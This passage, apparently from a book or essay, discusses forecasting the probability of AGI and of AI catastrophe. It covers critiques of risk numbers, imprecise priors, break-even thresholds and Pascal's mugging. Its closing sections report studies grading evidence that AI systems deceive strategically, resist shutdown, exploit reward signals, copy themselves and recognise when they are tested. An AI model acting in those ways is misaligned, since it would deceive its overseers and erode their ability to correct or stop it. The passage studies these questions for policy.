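| After other people's estimates | 20%, the average of his own figure and the panel's 15% |
| What would change it | Whether AI designs a test of AI systems that METR's staff find useful by the end of 2028 |

He keeps his own estimate and the average on separate lines, as Lewis advises, so that a colleague who wants to combine his judgement with the panel's doesn't count the panel twice. The ranges are wide, and he shouldn't narrow them to look more expert.

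For the last entry, he needs to choose his probabilities before 2028. With the earlier figures of a 70% chance of success if AGI is coming by 2036 and 35% if it isn't, success would raise his own estimate from 26% to 41%, and failure would lower it to 14%. He currently gives success a 44% chance and failure 56%. Weighted by those chances, the two possible estimates average 26%, which matches his current estimate, as it should.

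## Whether to give a number at all, and how to act on it

Emil can defend his 20% probability of AGI by pointing to tests, surveys and the history of research. Far less evidence supports any estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and some critics think governments should ignore all such estimates. Even if they did, governments would still have to decide what to do about the danger.

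### The case against numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out that nobody would take seriously a forecast that aliens have an 80% chance of landing on Earth within ten years just because it included a number. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by appealing to past cases, a theory or her own judgement, and that all three fail for human extinction by AI.

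Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past cases. Two insurers who compare a driver with different sets of drivers might get risks that differ by 20%, which is close enough to run a business. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps us predict whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

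Theory helps astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. We have no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters estimate how much computation AGI needs from how much the brain performs, but even a perfect estimate would not show how likely we are to lose control of AGI.

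That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the numbers it produces as guesses. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero. The participants' written reasons contained no quantitative models, only speculation that anyone might offer.

A forecaster's track record can't justify her guess either, they argue. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, we would need about a trillion forecasts to confidently tell the two forecasters apart using the squared-error score, and about a hundred million using a logarithmic score.

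These numbers are so large because only one event in a hundred in the example has a probability below 1%. A test made up of rare events would be much quicker. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three to happen. If each event's true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, and that result would have only a 5% chance if her 1% were right. So we can find out whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers in general, but not whether she exaggerates this one, because skill with other rare events may not carry over to AI.

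Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up, since a forecaster who is unsure of the probability scores best by reporting a figure near the top of her range. But if she gives equal weight to 2% and 0.02%, her probability is their ordinary average, about 1%, for the same reason that the ordinary average was right for a bet in the dispute over Bates's forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is stronger. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. If it bans the open release of AI models, "some forecasters said 3%" is a poor reason to give the companies and users harmed by the ban when other forecasters gave a probability near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to private forecasting, or to forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where a record of success would be meaningful. But forecasters have had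 little success even there, since both experts and superforecasters gave low probabilities to the AI results of 2025.

The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similar view from history. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he points out that nobody at the start of printing foresaw its consequences, which included the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats extinction by AI as a distant possibility, like every other specific future. He also thinks that arguing about such futures misleads people. They become gloomier the longer they argue, because destruction is easier to describe than the countless adjustments that hold a society together.

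*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes the objection in Bayesian terms. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable ways of modelling an event give roughly the same figure, given the evidence. The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical because observations of orbits move everyone's estimate towards the same value. The essay argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because another year without one is equally likely on a theory that predicts eventual disaster and on a theory that predicts a good outcome. The Bayes factor for each such year is therefore 1, so estimates continue to depend on the prior.

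The essay adds that people may draw opposite conclusions from the same event, as when the repaired faults made one observer more worried and another less.

Another argument is that if a catastrophe is defined as a *permanent* loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can prove that one has happened, because people might still recover later. The essay uses the theory of computation to show that any workable test for permanence will misclassify some futures. Forecasters can still estimate the probability, just as doctors estimate the chance that a patient's paralysis is permanent without waiting forever to find out. A forecaster who dislikes the word "permanent" can estimate the chance of extinction instead.

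The claim about Bayes factors is more serious, but it holds only for theories that agree on everything up to the disaster. A theory that put the risk at 1% a year from the start would give a hundred years without a disaster only a 37% chance, so those years would count against it. Rival theories also tend to disagree about things we can observe before any disaster, such as whether AI systems resist being switched off.

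The essay itself recommends looking for such observations. It suggests that opponents name an event that would have to come before the catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources, and agree beforehand which way it should move their estimates. The question about self-copying models in the adversarial collaboration met these conditions, but the organisers expected its answer to narrow the gap between opponents only slightly.

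### Doubt in both directions

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to give numbers make forecasts anyway. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. She asks how large that increase would be. Words such as "negligible" and "unlikely" mean very different things to different people, as a survey of 23 NATO officers showed.

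Numbers don't remove every misunderstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the risk of doom at only 15%. But the number at least let her listeners see that they disagreed with her about what optimism meant.

Giving numbers also makes mistakes easier to find. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at one in a million and says that a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which she thinks is 1% likely, would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times her stated estimate. Hickman describes the change as tenfold, which would be consistent, so "one in a thousand" is probably a slip. Readers could not have found it if the sceptic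 had said only that she was "hardly worried" and would become "somewhat concerned".

Her best evidence that forecasts of unusual events can be useful is a Metaculus question from December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This is only one success, and the question had many precedents and was answered within weeks, so it is weak evidence that forecasts about 2100 are useful. But it shows that a regularly updated probability can be a better summary of conflicting reports than a series of confident articles.

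If the estimates are unreliable, they may be too low as well as too high. One reader made this point in the comments under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and asked how they could then be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader agreed that good policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this. They accept that forecasters might underestimate the danger, but argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, and it may justify leaving AI unrestricted while the evidence is poor, but it can't justify believing that the danger is small. Governments also apply it selectively. They make the builder of a nuclear power station show that it is safe, and the people living nearby never agreed to the risk either.

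The same objection applies to Cowen. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten) reduces his reasoning to the claim that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. This is a little unfair, because Cowen's main reason for going ahead with AI is that the stable world we are used to is ending anyway, and AI at least offers large benefits in return. But he also expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, and a radical agnostic has no basis for that expectation.

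His claim that every specific scenario is unlikely doesn't settle the matter either. Each ticket in a lottery is very unlikely to win, but a group holding half the tickets has an even chance. To show that catastrophe is improbable, he would have to show that few of the possible futures contain one. *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk*, written by an AI optimist, adds that someone can foresee a near-term failure without foreseeing the distant future. An engineer can say that a reactor design is likely to melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society.

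None of this sets a minimum for the probability. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to the common assumption that if a bad event has precedents, an unprecedented one that is orders of magnitude worse must have at least a 1% or 5% chance. The objection is fair because, as Karnofsky argued against the donor who never assigned a probability below one in a million, the same minimum can't hold for every claim.

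### A set of priors

Someone who finds both 0.1% and 20% defensible may not want to choose between them. She can hold a set of priors, update each by Bayes' rule and report the resulting range. Philosophers call this imprecise probability. Econometricians do something similar when their data narrow a quantity to a region instead of a point. Emil came close to this when he noted that other priors would give him anything from 4% to 63%, but he still settled on 20%.

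A decision-maker with a single probability picks the option that does best on average. With a set of priors, the usual rule is that one option is better than another only if it does better on average under every prior in the set. Suppose a government is considering a safeguard that would certainly prevent a $1 trillion AI accident, and its advisers' priors for the accident range from 0.1% to 20%.

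| Price of the safeguard | Net gain if the risk is 0.1% | Net gain if the risk is 20% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $199.5 billion | Buy it |
| $20 billion | −$19 billion | $180 billion | None |
| $300 billion | −$299 billion | −$100 billion | Don't buy it |

The cheap safeguard is worth buying and the expensive one isn't, whichever adviser is right, so the government doesn't need to settle the probability in those cases. The rule gives no answer for the $20 billion safeguard. This is the main objection to imprecise probabilities, and it is serious because the government can't avoid choosing. While it waits for an answer, it goes without the safeguard, just as if it had decided not to buy it.

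The government could add a rule for such cases, like choosing the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. That loss is $200 billion without the safeguard and $20 billion with it, so the government would buy the safeguard. But here the rule gives the same answer as believing the most worried adviser, so anyone who wanted the purchase to go ahead would only have to get one sufficiently worried person onto the panel.

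The edges of the set are also as hard to justify as a single number. Adding an adviser who says 40% would change the verdict on the $300 billion safeguard from "don't buy" to no verdict. The government can't avoid this problem by including every probability between 0 and 1, because then evidence wouldn't narrow the set. For example, if evidence multiplied all possible odds by 10, the result would still be all possible odds.

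Another objection involves betting. Suppose a person's probabilities for AGI by 2036 run from 10% to 60%. Someone offers her a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by then, and another for 45 cents that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Neither ticket is a good buy at every probability in her range, so the rule lets her refuse both. But together they cost 95 cents and always pay a dollar, so she has turned down a guaranteed profit. She can avoid this by considering the two offers together, but related choices often arrive years apart.

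Imprecise probabilities are still a good way to record doubt and to identify which decisions depend on the disputed probability. They are less useful for making those decisions.

### How high is high enough

The table also shows that the government never needed the exact probability. It needed to know whether the probability was above the point at which the safeguard pays for itself:

break-even probability = cost / (loss × share of the risk removed)

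The $20 billion safeguard removes all the risk, so it is worth buying if the risk is above 2%. If it removed only half the risk, the threshold would be 4%. Advisers who put the risk at 5% and 15% should both vote for it in either case, despite their disagreement.

The same calculation works for an existential catastrophe, with rougher inputs. Suppose a government values each of the world's 8 billion lives at $1 million. A $10 billion inspection programme that cut the risk by a tenth would break even at a probability of about 1 in 80,000. If stopping AI development for decades cost $100 trillion in lost benefits and halved the risk, it would break even at 2.5%.

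At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Under these invented costs, both should support the inspections, but only the concerned participant should support the halt. Their disagreement about the probability therefore matters most for the most expensive policies. One sceptic in that study called a 1% risk high, so a person can think catastrophe is unlikely and still consider the risk too high.

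Narayanan and Kapoor agree that even a 1% risk would justify increasing spending on AI safety by orders of magnitude and considering measures as drastic as stopping development. This is why they object so strongly to accepting the 1% estimate on trust.

The least certain input is often the share of the risk that a policy removes. Another reader of their essay illustrated this with asteroids. If we were sure we could deflect any asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but it would be foolish to close the deflection programme. So a policymaker needs the probability both with and without the policy. For AI, the reader doubted that anyone could define the probability without the policy, because companies work on controlling their systems anyway to make them useful. Comparing a specific policy with what companies already plan to do gives both probabilities a meaning,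 though both are still hard to estimate.

A policy meant to reduce the risk could even increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that restricting AI development would make a catastrophe more likely, and if they are right, no estimate of the risk, however high, would justify the restrictions. Two people who agree on the probability of catastrophe can therefore recommend opposite policies.

Hickman asks policymakers to decide how much risk they are willing to accept and which events would show that the risk had become too high. Forecasters can help identify those events, but how much risk to accept is a value judgement.

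### Vast stakes and tiny probabilities

The break-even formula causes trouble when the possible loss is enormous, because even a tiny probability then justifies acting. The stranger who wanted five dollars to save a googolplex of lives exploited this. Suppose he promises to save only 10^20 lives, and his listener thinks there is one chance in 10^15 that he can. If she gives him the five dollars, the expected number of lives saved is 100,000. If she lowers her probability, he can raise his promise. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

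Narayanan and Kapoor think a similar idea drives some concern about AI. If a trillion trillion people could live after us, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save an expected trillion lives, which would outweigh any other cause. But the case for taking AI risk seriously doesn't depend on counting future people. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to an expected 80 million deaths. People reasonably insure their houses against fires that are less than 1% likely.

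Karnofsky proposed a remedy for the mugger in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), on the blog of the charity evaluator he co-founded. He argued that a donor should treat an estimate of how much good her money will do as evidence, and combine it with a prior based on what such projects usually achieve. The less reliable the estimate, the closer she should stay to the prior. If the prior and the errors in the estimate both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives

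adjusted estimate = prior + (estimate − prior) × s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the prior, meaning how much such projects typically vary, and e is the typical error of the estimate.

Suppose the prior is normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 10 with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1 shrinks to 5. If the estimate is a wild guess, its error is about as large as the estimate, and it shrinks to about 0.1.

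| Estimate, with an error of the same size | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

Beyond a certain point, the donor should expect less benefit as the guess gets higher, so the mugger can't win by raising his offer further.

Shrinking also corrects a mistake that careful people make when they compare many options. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the option with the highest estimate usually disappoints, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose no option is worth anything, and each estimate has a random error with a typical size of 1. The best of three will appear to be worth about 0.85 on average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Someone who examines a hundred ways to improve the world and picks the most impressive one has probably overestimated it.

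The formula's weak point is its bell-curve prior, which treats a project a hundred times better than the typical spread as practically impossible. The formula therefore starts by assuming much of what it concludes. Suppose instead that one project in 1,000 is worth 10,000 units and the rest are worth 1, and that an estimate of 10,000 is ten times as likely for an exceptional project as for an ordinary one. Such an estimate raises the chance that the project is exceptional to about 1%, which makes its expected value about 100. The bell-curve formula, with an error as large as the estimate, gives 0.0001. A donor who believes that a few causes do vastly more good than the rest, as Karnofsky came to believe about some global risks, should use the prior with exceptional projects. But then she has to defend the 1 in 1,000, and if she puts no limit on how good an exceptional project can be, the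 mugger can start bargaining again.

*My notes on why we can’t take expected value estimates*, a reader's summary of the essay, concludes that the adjustment is important but usually too difficult to write as a formula. For most decisions, the lesson is to prefer well-grounded estimates to shaky ones and to reject arguments that combine thin evidence with enormous promises.

For AI, the remedy works better on estimates of what a particular effort achieves than on estimates of the risk itself. Suppose a donor believes that $1 million for safety research would lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, which is equivalent to saving about eight of the people now alive. Nobody could measure a change that small, and the grant might even raise the risk. She should move her estimate most of the way back towards what research grants normally accomplish. The risk estimate may still be too high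 or too low, but it isn't a promise that someone can enlarge whenever she doubts it.

### Assessing danger without one number

Governments have asked for advice on AI without agreeing on a probability of catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

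For AI progress up to 2030, they use four scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Progress might stall, slow down, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate until systems match or surpass people at mental work. Each scenario has a historical parallel. For example, the speed of passenger aircraft climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, while the cost of reading DNA fell ever faster between 2000 and 2020. They call all four scenarios plausible and conclude that governments need plans for several of them.

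Calling scenarios "plausible" without giving probabilities avoids false precision and stops a planner from preparing only for the future she favours. But "plausible" can cover both a 2% chance and a 60% chance, and a government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each scenario. Bengio and colleagues quote probabilities where someone has collected them. They cite a pilot study in which the median AI forecaster gave a 20% chance that six years' worth of AI progress would soon happen in two, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

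Bengio and colleagues give no overall probability for loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They report that some experts find this implausible while others think it could lead to human extinction. They break the question into what AI systems can do, whether they tend to use those abilities against human intentions, and what access and permissions people give them. A government can act on the last of these without settling the other two, for example by limiting what AI may do in power grids or financial systems. Bengio and colleagues admit that it is still difficult to say how likely a system must be to undermine control before governments should require precautions, a problem that an overall probability would help to solve.

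In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence from 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as an AI deceiving people strategically, resisting shutdown, or making and maintaining copies of itself without help. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They answered each question with "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority view became the score.

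A single "insufficient" score made a study's finding speculative. Depending on the direction of the result, mostly cautious scores made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, and mostly reasonable scores made it highly plausible or highly implausible. The studies of each property were then combined.

| Property | Number of studies | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |
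| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Exploiting flaws in the reward signal | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Pursuing the wrong goal outside training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Awareness of its own situation | 6 | Weakly implausible |

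They call the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", and stress that this describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. They chose grades partly because the studies rarely discuss probabilities, and because a reader can check a judgement about an experiment more easily than a guess about the future. They didn't calculate a combined grade because nobody has a tested model of how the properties would work together.

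The method meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification better than a survey of experts does, because a critic can dispute the score given to a particular study. But its results also depend on judgement, and more generous scorers could change the grade for awareness to weakly plausible. Bengio and colleagues had reported in February that leading models were beginning to show reliably that they could recognise when someone was testing them. The two assessments are easier to reconcile because Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only until August 2025 and covered models only up to the middle of that year.

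Evidence can also get a weak grade because nobody could responsibly run a better experiment. The most convincing evidence that AI can escape and maintain itself would be an AI that did so in the outside world. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn regulators against demanding the same standard of evidence for loss of control as for risks that are easier to test. They advise against both dismissing the danger and taking drastic measures in the short term. They mainly recommend funding more realistic tests, independent evaluators and incident reporting, which would be worth having whether the probability of loss of control is 0.1% or 20%.
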